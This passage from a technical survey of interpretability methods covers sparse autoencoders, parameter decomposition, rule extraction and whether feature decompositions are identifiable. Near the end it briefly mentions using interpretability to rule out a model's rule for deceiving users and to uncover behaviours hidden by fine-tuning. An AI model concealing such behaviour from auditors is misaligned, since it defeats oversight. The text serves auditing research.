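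The blocks often had clear meanings. For one occurrence of the word "a", four blocks in the same layer represented the current word, the previous word ("under"), the position in the text (around 118) and the topic (licences and permission). The four blocks usually kept these roles for other words, as variables should.

The method also found useful blocks in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a larger model. Huang and Hahn gave it texts which stated, for example, that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then had it complete a sentence about Planck's prize. The model repeated the false statement about 60% of the time. They then replaced the contents of one 256-dimensional block with those from a version of the text about an invented person, about whom the model had learned nothing in training. With this change, the model repeated the text's claim every time. When the replacement instead came from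 a version in which only the first mention of Planck had an invented name, the model gave the true answer as often as it had without any replacement. The block therefore seems to carry facts about a person that the model learned in training, but not information from the text it was given. A different block, with 64 dimensions, had the opposite role.

These results are more convincing than the grammar experiments in one respect, because changing the blocks changed the output in the predicted way. But the search started with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, which were too coarse to isolate a variable with only a few possible values, such as whether a text is positive or negative. Huang and Hahn also could not interpret some of the smaller blocks.

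## From features to the computations that connect them

A rule specifies how features determine the output, which a list of features leaves out. Suppose one network follows the rule "yes if A and B, or if C", and another follows "yes if A and B, but not C". A perfect tool for finding features could return the same list for both: A, B, C, "A and B" and "yes". The networks might differ only in the weight from C to "yes", which is positive in the first network and negative in the second.

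The counter latent that Menon and colleagues found leaves the same gap because it does not show how each symbol changes the count. To fill the gap, a method has to find which parts of a network affect which others and how their effects combine.

### Rules between groups of neurons

In *What's in the Box?*, Fischer, Olah and Vreeken (2021) looked for such connections in activations. Their unsupervised algorithm, ExplaiNN, searches for rules of the form X → Y, where X and Y are sets of neurons in different layers. Such a rule means that when the neurons in X are active, those in Y tend to be active too.

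In the two-neuron network for "yes if A and B, or if C", a search of this kind could find four rules. A and B together predict the first middle neuron, C predicts the second, and each middle neuron predicts "yes". Combined, the four rules give the whole task rule.

A large network has far too many candidate rules. Two layers of 500 neurons allow 250,000 rules with just one neuron on each side. ExplaiNN chooses among them using the minimum description length principle, under which the best set of rules minimizes the combined length of the rules and the data described using them.

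For example, suppose a neuron is active on 100 of 1,000 inputs. An efficient code needs about 469 bits to record which ones. Suppose an earlier neuron is also active on 100 inputs, and the later neuron is active on 90 of those and 10 of the rest. If the earlier neuron's activity is already known, recording the later neuron's takes only about 126 bits. A rule linking the two neurons is therefore worth including if writing it down takes fewer than the 343 bits it saves.

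Fischer and colleagues report that their rules revealed traits shared by several classes, traits specific to one class, and how networks build larger patterns from smaller ones. But a short description of the activations may not describe the mechanism. If C occurred in the data only when A and B were also present, the rule "C → first neuron" would always hold, even though no weight connects C to that neuron. Detecting the mistake would require intervening on C or inspecting the weights.

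### Grouping predictions by the weights they use

In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023), Michaud, Liu and colleagues started from a language model's weights. For each of many predictions, they calculated a gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the prediction's error would change if each weight changed slightly. They then clustered predictions whose gradients pointed in similar directions. These predictions depend on the same weights, so they probably share a mechanism, even if the texts have little else in common.

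Comparing gradients can distinguish the two small networks, even though they give the same answers. In the two-neuron network, the "yes" for A and B depends only on the weights of the first neuron, and the "yes" for C only on those of the second, so the two gradients have a cosine of 0 (leaving out the final neuron's constant). In the one-neuron network, both answers pass through the same neuron, and the cosine is 0.58.

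The example also shows a familiar weakness of clustering, which has to put each prediction in a single group. When A, B and C are all present, the two-neuron network uses both sets of weights, and the gradient has a cosine of 0.82 with the gradient for A and B and 0.58 with the gradient for C.

In the language model, one group contained predictions that continued a numerical sequence, and another contained line breaks that kept lines of text to a fixed width. Nobody had planted these skills in the model, so there was no correct grouping to compare the groups with. Each group plausibly corresponds to a separate mechanism, but this is unproven. Even a correct group would show only when the network uses a mechanism, and someone would still have to work out the mechanism's steps.

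### Turning a recurrent network into a program

Michaud and colleagues got as far as explicit rules in *Opening the AI Black Box*, published in 2024, by working with small recurrent networks. Automaton extraction produces a table of transitions between states. Their method looks for a formula that replaces the table:

1. Train a small recurrent network on a task.
2. Look for a regular grid among its hidden states, and label the grid points with whole numbers.
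3. Search for short formulas that give the next state and the output from the current state and the next symbol.
4. Write the formulas as a computer program.

In the odd-even network, for example, a − 2b turns the hidden state into a single number s, which is 0 for "even" and 1 for "odd". The new s is 1 if exactly one of the old s and the new symbol is 1, and this formula covers every transition. For a rule with many states, such as adding long numbers, a formula can be much shorter than a table.

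The method solved 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, including 13 that GPT-4, a leading language model at the time, did not. GPT-4 solved 30 of the 62 by writing programs. Because the researchers knew what each program should do, the result is good evidence that a network's internal states can sometimes yield the full task rule. However, the method depends on hidden states that form a neat grid, which is much less likely in a large language model.

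### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition applies the idea behind sparse autoencoders to weights instead of activations. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) argues that if training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, the weights are a natural place to look for them. These methods assume that a network has many mechanisms but uses only a few on each input.

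The earliest of these methods, attribution-based parameter decomposition, comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It writes the network's weights as a sum of components, each as large as the whole network. For each input, it estimates how much each component contributes to the output and keeps only the strongest contributors. Training pushes the components to add up to the original weights, to be simple, and to reproduce the network's output when only a few are active.

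Components of this size take a lot of compute, and the results are sensitive to the settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) therefore uses much smaller parts and trains a separate network to predict which parts are needed for each input. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extends this approach to a complete language model, using a method called adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD).

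The smaller parts are rank-one subcomponents. A layer stores its weights in a matrix W, which turns an input activation a into an output. A rank-one subcomponent is a matrix that reads one direction, v, and writes to one direction, u. Its output is u multiplied by the projection of a onto v. VPD writes each matrix as a sum:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which allows for mechanisms in superposition. A correction term makes up any difference between the sum of the subcomponents and W.

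For the two-neuron network, two subcomponents are enough for the first layer: P, which reads A + B and writes to the first neuron, and Q, which reads C and writes to the second. If only C is present, removing P changes nothing because P's input is zero. If only A is present, P is active, but the first neuron outputs ReLU(1 − 1) = 0 with P and ReLU(−1) = 0 without it, so P is still unnecessary.

VPD learns the subcomponents and their importance together:

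1. A second network reads the original network's activations and gives each subcomponent a causal importance g at each token. An importance of 0 means that the subcomponent can be removed there without affecting the output, and 1 means that it cannot.
2. VPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1. A fully important subcomponent always keeps its full strength, while an unimportant one can have any strength from 0 to 1.
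3. VPD runs the network with the masked weights and compares its output with the original.
4. It does this with random values of r, and with values that an optimisation procedure has chosen to do as much damage as possible. The second choice is the adversarial ablation that gives the method its name.
5. Training adjusts the subcomponents and importances to reduce the damage, while a minimality loss pushes the importances towards 0.

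The minimality loss is the sum of gᵖ over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, so the loss increasingly resembles a count of the subcomponents in use. Another penalty discourages subcomponents that serve several unrelated purposes by multiplying each subcomponent's total use by roughly the logarithm of that total. This penalty is about 9,970 for one subcomponent that is important on 1,000 tokens, but about 8,970 in total for two that divide those tokens equally. Without it, VPD's training objective would not favor separating two mechanisms that fit into one rank-one matrix.

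### Why unimportant parts must be removable in any combination

A weaker test would remove all the parts judged unimportant at once and check whether the output stays the same. This test can miss parts that matter. If one part adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so both look unimportant, even though removing only one would change the output by 5.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe a more extreme case, in which someone invents a separate component for every training example, each designed to give the right output for that example alone. This decomposition would pass the weaker test perfectly, even if the person had never looked inside the network. It would fail the stricter test because components meant for other examples would interfere when left switched on.

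Random masks often miss this kind of interference. Suppose that, of 1,000 unimportant subcomponents, half add 0.01 to the output and half subtract 0.01. Switching each on or off at random usually changes the total by about 0.16, but keeping only the ones that add changes it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues found that, without adversarial training, an optimiser could find masks that made the network perform worse than random guessing.

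The same example shows why the strictest version of the test may be too strict. Circuits in superposition always interfere slightly with one another, and an optimiser free to choose any masks could add up this harmless noise until it overwhelmed the output. For evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the optimiser use the same r for every input in a batch, so it has to find faults that affect many inputs. They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

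### Clustering subcomponents into components

A rank-one subcomponent belongs to a single weight matrix, but a mechanism may use several matrices in several layers. VPD therefore has a separate clustering step, which groups subcomponents that are important on the same tokens. A group counts as important whenever any of its members is. The clustering minimises this description length:

cost = sum over groups of s × (log₂ k + α × r)

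Here s is the number of tokens on which the group is important, k is the number of groups, and r is the number of subcomponents in the group (a different r from the one in the masks). The log₂ k term is the number of bits needed to name the group each time the network uses it, and the other term is the description length of the group's contents. The researcher chooses α.

For example, suppose two subcomponents are each important on 100 tokens, with 1,024 groups and α = 1. If they are kept separate, their total description length is 2 × 100 × (10 + 1) = 2,200. If they are always important together, merging them reduces this to 100 × (10 + 2) = 1,200. If they are never important together, merging increases it to 200 × 12 = 2,400, so they should stay separate. In this example, merging shortens the description when both are important on more than about a sixth of each one's tokens.

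The program starts with every subcomponent in its own group and merges pairs until only one group remains. It usually chooses one of the best-scoring merges, with some randomness to avoid getting stuck with a poor early choice. It then goes back to the point where further merging stopped improving the score.

One resulting component combined a subcomponent in the second layer with two in the third, and all three responded mainly to opening angle brackets. The number of groups depends on α, much as the result of k-means depends on k, and Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully. The clustering also compares importances only at the same token, so it could miss mechanisms that read information at one token and use it at another, which are common in language models. Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used the clusters because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually, so the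 step meant to join parts into whole mechanisms is the least tested part of the method.

### Recovery in toy models

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* reports that attribution-based decomposition identified the known mechanisms of three toy models with a small error. One was the network Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition, where each feature's share of the weights is a reasonable candidate for a mechanism. Another spread its representations over more than one layer.

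The stochastic method identified the mechanisms of toy models more accurately than the earlier method and avoided its tendency to make the recovered weights too small. Bushnaq and colleagues report that researchers have also used parameter decomposition to find induction heads in a small transformer. Induction heads are attention mechanisms that continue repeated sequences. If B followed A earlier in the text, they predict B after the next A.

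These results are encouraging because the mechanisms did not have to line up with neurons or layers. But the toy networks were trained, so researchers had to identify the mechanisms before they could score the recovery, and in one case that identification came into doubt.

This model is called "compressed computation", although it differs from the network for pairs of inputs that Newgas studied. It receives 100 inputs, most of them zero at any one time, and has to apply a ReLU to each. It has only 50 neurons, but its error was lower than it would be if it handled 50 inputs and ignored the rest. This suggested that it was computing 100 functions by sharing neurons among them.

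*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* offers a different explanation. The model's residual connection, which carries the inputs past the neurons to the output, was noisy and mixed the inputs slightly. The training target therefore became, in effect, the ReLUs plus some of this mixture. The model's advantage grew with the amount of mixing and vanished without it, so its neurons had apparently learned to deal with the mixture.

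The objection makes the decomposition's success less informative, though it doesn't show that the decomposition returned the wrong weights. Agreement with 100 expected mechanisms is weak evidence if researchers misunderstood how the network achieved its results.

A later experiment produced a version of the model that does seem to share its neurons. The researchers removed the residual connection and trained the network on the fourth power of its errors instead of the square. This change in the loss makes it better to handle all the inputs moderately well than to handle half of them perfectly. For example, errors of 0.8 on each of two inputs have a higher total square than errors of 0 and 1 (1.28 against 1), but a lower total fourth power (0.82 against 1).

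In the resulting network, each input strongly activates its own combination of five to seven neurons, and the output weights identify the input from that combination. Given the combinations, three numbers describe the network well enough to come within 13% of its training loss. The researchers plan to test parameter decomposition on this network, whose mechanism they understand much better.

### Results on a language model

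Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, trained on a large collection of text called the Pile. They divided 24 weight matrices into 38,912 subcomponents, about 10,000 of which were still in use after training. On average, about 205 were important at each token.

The table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents switched on. The last column gives the share of the original training computation it took for the full model to predict equally well.

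| Weights in use | Prediction loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones at full strength, others at random strength | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only the important ones | 2.94 | 12% |

The decomposition keeps much of the model's behaviour, but even a small increase in loss can amount to undoing most of a model's training. The decomposition also falls far short of its own strict test, because masking some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts changes the output a great deal. After 20 steps of optimising the masks, the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between the masked and original outputs, was 0.83. After 320 steps it was 40, compared with 67 when all the weight matrices are removed.

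Methods that split activations commonly produce more and narrower latents when given a larger dictionary. VPD avoided this fault, and when Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. Different random starts still gave rather different subcomponents. The closest rank-one matrices from two runs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.28, although this is well above the 0.01 for matrices at the start of training.

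Some connections between subcomponents can be written as rules. An attention layer compares a query from the current token with keys from earlier tokens to determine how much attention each earlier token gets. A query subcomponent and a key subcomponent contribute the product of their activations, multiplied by a strength that is fixed for each distance between the tokens. The pair works like an "and" because its contribution is large only if both are active.

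One query subcomponent responded to forms of "to be" and similar verbs, and a key subcomponent responded to the word "it". Together they detected phrases such as "it is" and "it seemed", but they also responded when the "it" belonged to an earlier, unrelated sentence. The model's rule is roughly "a linking verb now, and 'it' somewhere before", which is looser than the grammatical rule a person might guess from typical examples.

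For longer computations, Bushnaq and colleagues drew attribution graphs, in which arrows connect subcomponents. An arrow's strength is how sensitive one subcomponent is to another, multiplied by the other's activation and importance. For the text "The princess lost", the model predicted "her" as the next word with a probability of 0.59. The graph for this prediction had 150 subcomponents. One of its two strongest pathways carried the information that "princess" is female forward to the next word, and the other detected the verb "lost" and promoted pronouns.

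When the researchers selected subcomponents without using random or adversarial masks, only six remained, in nearly the same two pathways. These six raised the probability of "her" to 0.90, higher than in the full model, but with adversarial masks it fell below 0.0005. The six subcomponents were enough to produce the answer, but they left out much of what the model does to reach it, including suppressing other answers. The graph with 150 subcomponents was also incomplete, since adversarial masks reduced its probability for "her" to 0.44.

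A similar graph for "The prince lost" also had six parts, most of which were not specific to men. When the researchers ran the princess sentence with only those six parts, the model predicted "his". This suggests that the model's rule is to use "his" unless something indicates a woman, though the evidence comes from a single pair of sentences.

Attribution graphs still do not specify how the parts combine. A neuron that adds inputs A and B computes "A or B" if its threshold is 0.5 and "A and B" if its threshold is 1.5. When both inputs are present, the graph has the same arrows for either threshold. Bushnaq and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs show influence but not the function that connects one part to the next.

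They also edited the model by changing the output of a subcomponent that responded to the first character of emoticons. The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, which supports their interpretation of the subcomponent. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples achieved the same change with fewer side effects. The researchers chose this task because the model had subcomponents that seemed to deal only with emoticons.

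### Rules for neurons when the inputs have names

Explicit rules are much easier to extract when researchers already have the right vocabulary. OthelloGPT is a transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. A move is legal if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The model learned only from sequences of moves, but more than 99% of its predictions are legal.

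*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) described the model's neurons with decision trees. A decision tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions. Here the questions could cover whether a square was empty, held the player's disc or held the opponent's, which move came last, and which discs that move flipped. Each prediction used at most four questions.

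Each path to a high activation gives a list of conditions joined by "and", and the paths are joined by "or". For example, a neuron might be active if one square is empty, the next square on the diagonal has an opponent's disc, and the one after that has the player's own. This pattern makes a move to the empty square legal.

In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation (an R² above 0.7) for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The rest may depend on longer conditions, continuous quantities, or computations shared among many neurons.

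Singh and colleagues then tested whether the model uses these neurons as the trees suggest. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two patterns that make a move there legal. They set the neurons for one pattern to zero and used the other pattern as a control. If the trees are correct, the move should become less probable when the first pattern makes it legal, but not when the control pattern does.

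| Effect on the legal move | All 60 squares | Control | 48 outer squares | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 10% of its original probability | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Fell below 1% of its original probability | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The effects were clearly stronger for the target pattern, so the neurons contribute to the behaviour the trees describe. They are only part of the mechanism, since the move usually kept more than a tenth of its original probability. The results for the 48 outer squares also somewhat overstate how well the intervention works, because Singh and colleagues left out the 12 squares near the centre after seeing that it worked poorly there.

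This method is not unsupervised, because the researchers supplied a list of relevant board features and their correct values for every position. The trees only had to find the right combinations of features. Singh and colleagues obtained similar results when they replaced the true values with readings from the model's activations, but earlier researchers had used labelled board positions to find the directions for most of those readings. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* (Sovrano, Dominici and Langheinrich, 2026) also relies on a supplied vocabulary to link neurons to rules about arithmetic. Another language model proposed the conditions, such as "the first number is divisible by 3".

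## Whether the data single out one decomposition

Singh and colleagues could write rules for OthelloGPT's neurons because they already knew which properties of the board mattered. An unsupervised method also has to find the properties, and it can do that reliably only if one set fits the activations better than all others. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data, together with stated assumptions, leave only one possible value for it. Two dictionaries count as the same answer if they differ only in the order of their directions, or only because one has longer directions and correspondingly smaller strengths.

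If the right decomposition is not identifiable, collecting more data does not help, because the wrong ones fit the new data equally well.

### Two features that no method can separate

Suppose a layer has two dimensions and represents two features, with strengths s₁ along the horizontal axis and s₂ along the vertical one. The strengths are independent, and each follows a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and variance 1. The probability density at each point is then

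p(s₁, s₂) = (1/2π) × e^(−(s₁² + s₂²)/2)

Since s₁² + s₂² is the squared distance from the centre, the density depends only on that distance, and the cloud of activations is perfectly round. Rotating the axes by an angle θ gives two other candidate features:

u = s₁ cos θ + s₂ sin θ

v = −s₁ sin θ + s₂ cos θ

Both u and v are again Gaussian with variance 1. Their covariance is −cos θ sin θ + sin θ cos θ = 0, and because they are jointly Gaussian, this makes them independent. The pair (u, v) therefore has the same distribution as (s₁, s₂) at every angle θ. If s₁ is "red" and s₂ is "round", then at 45 degrees u is an equal mixture of the two, and no calculation on the activations could show that u is the wrong feature.

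If the two variances differ, the cloud is an ellipse with visible long and short axes. These axes are the true feature directions only if the true directions are perpendicular. Many pairs of non-perpendicular directions can produce the same ellipse.

Rotation can also make the decomposition ambiguous when the features are not Gaussian. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that try to give each independent cause of variation in the data, such as an object's colour or position, its own number. In *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, they proved that this is impossible without assumptions about both the model and the data. Any two or more independent continuous factors can be transformed in infinitely many ways into new factors that have the same distribution, even though each new factor depends on all the old ones.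 One way is to stretch each factor until it follows a bell curve, rotate, and then reverse the stretching. A model built on the new factors can produce the same data as a model built on the true ones.

The theorem applies to methods that allow any relationship between the factors and the data. Locatello and colleagues also tested existing methods, which enforced the properties that their training rewarded. But the researchers apparently could not tell without labels which trained models had separated the factors well.

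### Assumptions that restore a single answer

Independent component analysis (ICA) rules out the stretching by restricting the relationship to a linear one. It assumes that each activation is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by an independent strength. By a standard theorem, the data determine the directions, up to order, sign and scale, if the directions are linearly independent (which requires no more features than dimensions) and at most one of the strengths is Gaussian.

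For example, suppose that s₁ and s₂ are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The activations then lie at the four corners of a square. At 45 degrees, u is √2, 0 or −√2, and whenever u is not 0, v has to be 0. The rotated features are uncorrelated but clearly dependent, so ICA can reject them. It can find the right angle from the average fourth power of u, which is

E[u⁴] = 1 + sin²(2θ)

This average is 1 when the axis lines up with a feature and rises to 2 halfway between two features. For Gaussian features it would be 3 at every angle, so minimising it would not single out any axis.

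In superposition, a layer has more features than dimensions, and this theorem no longer applies. Dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes SAEs, relies on sparsity instead. Suppose that every activation contains at most k features. The dictionary is then unique, up to order and scale, if two conditions hold:

- No set of up to 2k directions contains one that is a weighted sum of the others.
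- The data contain enough varied samples of every combination of k features. In general, k + 1 samples per combination are sufficient.

The condition on directions prevents an activation from having two sparse descriptions. If two different sets of k features gave the same activation, subtracting one from the other would leave at most 2k directions that cancel out, which the condition rules out. The three features at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock satisfy the condition when only one is present at a time, but not when two can be present. In that case, the features at 12 and 4, each with strength 1, add up to the same activation as the feature at 8 with strength −1. SAEs do not allow negative strengths, which removes this ambiguity.

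The condition on samples is very demanding. With 3,200 features, there are about 5 × 10⁵¹ combinations of 20, so no dataset could cover them all. TopK still recovered planted features in roughly these numbers from far less data, but the theorem doesn't explain why it succeeded.

Real activations may violate the assumptions in other ways. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, notes that if two features always occur together, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

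If two features always occur together with equal strength, only the sum of their directions appears in the data, and any other two directions with the same sum would fit the data equally well. Feature absorption involves a similar ambiguity, since a "poodle" feature never occurs without a "dog" feature. Some features may not be single directions, and nobody knows how many features a typical activation contains.

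### Many explanations of one small network

Mechanisms can be unidentifiable too. The Clock and the Pizza were two accounts of how networks add. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked how many accounts of a single network would pass researchers' usual tests. They trained a network to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is "yes" if exactly one of A and B is present. With two hidden layers of three neurons each, the network was small enough for them to check candidate explanations exhaustively.

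They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that can do the task alone. They removed neurons and connections in every possible combination and kept the 85 circuits that still gave all the right answers. For each circuit, they then looked for ways to label every neuron with a logic gate, such as "and" or "or", so that the gates fitted the activations and followed from one another. The circuits had 535.8 valid labellings on average, or 45,543 in total.

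Méloux and colleagues also worked in the opposite direction, from an algorithm to the network. XOR has many formulas, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A". They counted 56 of limited depth and tested two candidates on this network. For each intermediate step of an algorithm, they looked for neurons that might carry it out. They then copied those neurons' activations from a run on one input into a run on another, and checked whether the output changed as it should under that algorithm. They found 159 ways to assign an algorithm's steps to neurons that passed every test, including some for each algorithm.

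A smaller XOR network helps to explain why there are so many labellings, because it shows how spare neurons add to them. One neuron computes A + B, another computes ReLU(A + B − 1), and the output is the first minus twice the second. The A + B neuron takes the values 0, 1 and 2, so it is an "or" gate if the dividing line is at 0.5 and an "and" gate if the line is at 1.5. As in Kolen's objection to clustering, the description depends on where the observer draws the line. Here only the "or" label works, because the other neuron is already an "and" gate, and two "and" gates are both off whether one input is on or none is. But splitting the A + B neuron into two identical copies, each with half the output weight, allows three valid labellings, since one copy can be "or" while the other is either gate.

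The larger experiments are consistent with this. Méloux and colleagues trained networks on various logic functions and increased the size of the hidden layers from two neurons to five. The median number of circuit labellings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of placements from 8 to 3,700, leaving out networks where they found none. The circuit counts are probably too low, because the search skipped the least sparse circuits. No network had exactly one labelling. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four functions.

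They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s and searched its last few layers, which had three neurons each. That part alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. Any of them can be combined with the intact earlier layers, so the whole network has at least that many.

These counts overstate how much the explanations differ about the rule. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and many circuits may differ only by a redundant connection. A circuit that still works when the rest of the network is removed also may not be what the full network relies on. The result is still a serious problem for the tests, because many summaries of the same arithmetic passed them even though the researchers knew every weight in these networks. Preferring the simplest summary did not reduce them to one.

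### SAEs from different starting points

Nobody can list all the decompositions of a language model, but researchers can train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on the same model more than once and compare the results. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They used the same data in the same order and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights.

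Paulo and Belrose paired the latents one to one, as the MCC does, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and the cosine was at least 0.7 in both. Only 42% of the latents were shared, even though this threshold allows directions about 45 degrees apart. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on a layer of the larger model Llama 3 8B, 30% were shared.

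One possible explanation is that the layer has far more features than the SAE has latents, so each run finds a different selection. Training with seven more seeds, for nine SAEs in total, tests this. If every run picked at random from one large pool of equally findable features, a latent would have a 58% chance of being absent from any one other run, but only about a 1% chance of being absent from all the other eight. About 35% of latents appeared in only one of the nine SAEs. Many latents must therefore be much harder to find again than others, or else they don't correspond to features.

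Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a language model given that description could predict its activity with a score of 0.87. Its closest match in the other SAE pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Latents that appeared in more runs tended to have better descriptions, but a researcher who trained only one SAE would miss many interpretable latents.

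Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences to the shape of the loss, which has many local optima where training can stop. Their result therefore does not prove that the features are unidentifiable, because a dictionary could be unique in theory even if training rarely finds it. It shows that one SAE's latents are not a complete list of a layer's features, since two complete lists would have to match.

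Longer training increased the overlap between seeds, while larger dictionaries and more active latents reduced it. SAEs with an L1 penalty were more stable than TopK SAEs, and earlier researchers had found over 90% overlap with smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2. However, every seed may lead to the same wrong answer if that answer has a lower loss than the right one. L1 SAEs often settled on the same wrong diagonals in the experiment with colours and shapes, while TopK, the less stable design, recovered nearly all the planted features in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*.

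### What happens to a shovel when it is yellow

Another kind of instability appears within a single SAE when the input changes slightly. If latents represent separate properties that add up, "yellow shovel" should activate the latents for "shovel" and some more for "yellow". Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026), in *Beyond a Bag of Features*, tested this with 200 nouns in sentences such as "This is a shovel", adding up to five adjectives to each. They measured what share of the latents active at the noun without adjectives switched off when adjectives were added.

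Adding adjectives to a noun typically turned off 20% to 60% of the latents that were active for the noun alone, and the share grew with more adjectives. If 50 latents were active for "shovel", for example, a loss of 30% would leave 35 of them active for "yellow shovel". Some designs, such as TopK, cannot avoid such losses because they always keep the same number of latents active, so each new one displaces an old one. But the pattern also appeared with designs that have no fixed limit, in models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

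In a toy model with 70 planted features, the latents that sufficiently large SAEs used for two features together were, as expected, close to the combined latents for each feature alone. The method can therefore produce sets of latents that add up when the activations are sums of independent features, which makes its failure to do so on language models more interesting.

Feature absorption seems to explain only part of the loss, because Matryoshka SAEs, which should reduce absorption, showed much the same pattern. In the middle layers, about 60% of the lost latents had been active at an earlier layer. The model may already have used that information by then, or combined it with the adjective. The noun's activation may therefore really be different, and the SAE's different description of it may be accurate.

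The experiment by Bolik and colleagues casts doubt on an assumption behind the uniqueness theorems, that activations are sums of features which keep the same meaning in every combination. It is not direct evidence that several dictionaries fit equally well, because they did not compare rival dictionaries. The experiment also matters for recovering rules, because latents that switch off could create false exceptions to a rule, as they do in feature absorption.

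### Interpretable latents from random networks

If several decompositions fit, researchers might choose the one whose latents are easiest to describe. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether high description scores indicate learned structure. They trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights, whereas the partly random SAEs described earlier were trained on intact language models.

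The experiments used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some versions had all their weights replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. Some kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token, and had only the other weights randomized. Others were the models as they were before training. As a control, the trained model received new random numbers each time a token occurred, so even two occurrences of the same token had nothing in common.

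For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 latents and then used them to judge whether the right tokens were marked in new texts. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. Reconstruction measures were also broadly similar for trained and random versions. The gap between trained and random versions was wider in small models, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer network.

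Random networks can score well because language already contains many sparse features that are easy to describe. For example, the word "serendipitous" is rare, and even a random network gives it a different activation from other words. An SAE can find a latent for it, and "the word serendipitous" describes that latent very well. The latent correctly represents a pattern in the activations, but the pattern does not come from training.

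Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models when they used entropy to measure how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as it should if later layers represent more abstract properties. It was usually lower in random models and did not rise in this way. SAEs trained on real models therefore do seem to capture something the models learned in training. The usual score for descriptions does not detect this, so it is a poor way to choose between decompositions.

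### Whether one answer is necessary

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a pragmatically useful way to divide up activations, but don't regard it as a list of the features the model truly uses. Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation only has to help people predict or control a system. They point to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe different underlying quantities but make identical predictions.

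This is a good reply if the goal is to steer a model or detect a topic, because two different dictionaries could both do that well. It is much weaker if the goal is to show that a model has no rule for deceiving its users. That requires confidence that nothing is missing, and 35% of latents appeared in only one of nine SAEs, which is a reason to doubt it. Physicists also know that the two formulations of mechanics are equivalent because they can translate one into the other, but nobody has such a translation for two SAEs whose latents differ.

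### Evidence from weights and interventions

The rotation example considers only activations, but a researcher can also examine what the network does with them. Suppose the next layer computes ReLU(s₁) + ReLU(s₂). It applies ReLU separately to the horizontal and vertical coordinates, so these two axes have a special role in the network even though the cloud of points is round. If the next layer instead computes s₁² + s₂², the result is the same for every rotation, so there is no fact about which pair of axes the network uses.

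Weights can also show what has changed in a network. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. They report that this helped an auditor find behaviours that fine-tuning had hidden in the model. The comparison does not need a learned dictionary, so it avoids the choice between seeds.

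Interventions can still leave many options. All 159 placements in the XOR network had already passed a perfect set of interventions. Méloux and colleagues also describe a dispute about whether replacing activations can open "dormant" pathways that the network does not normally use. If it can, an intervention might succeed for the wrong reason. They suggest stricter standards that would require an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and justify leaving out any component.

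### Neurons as natural axes

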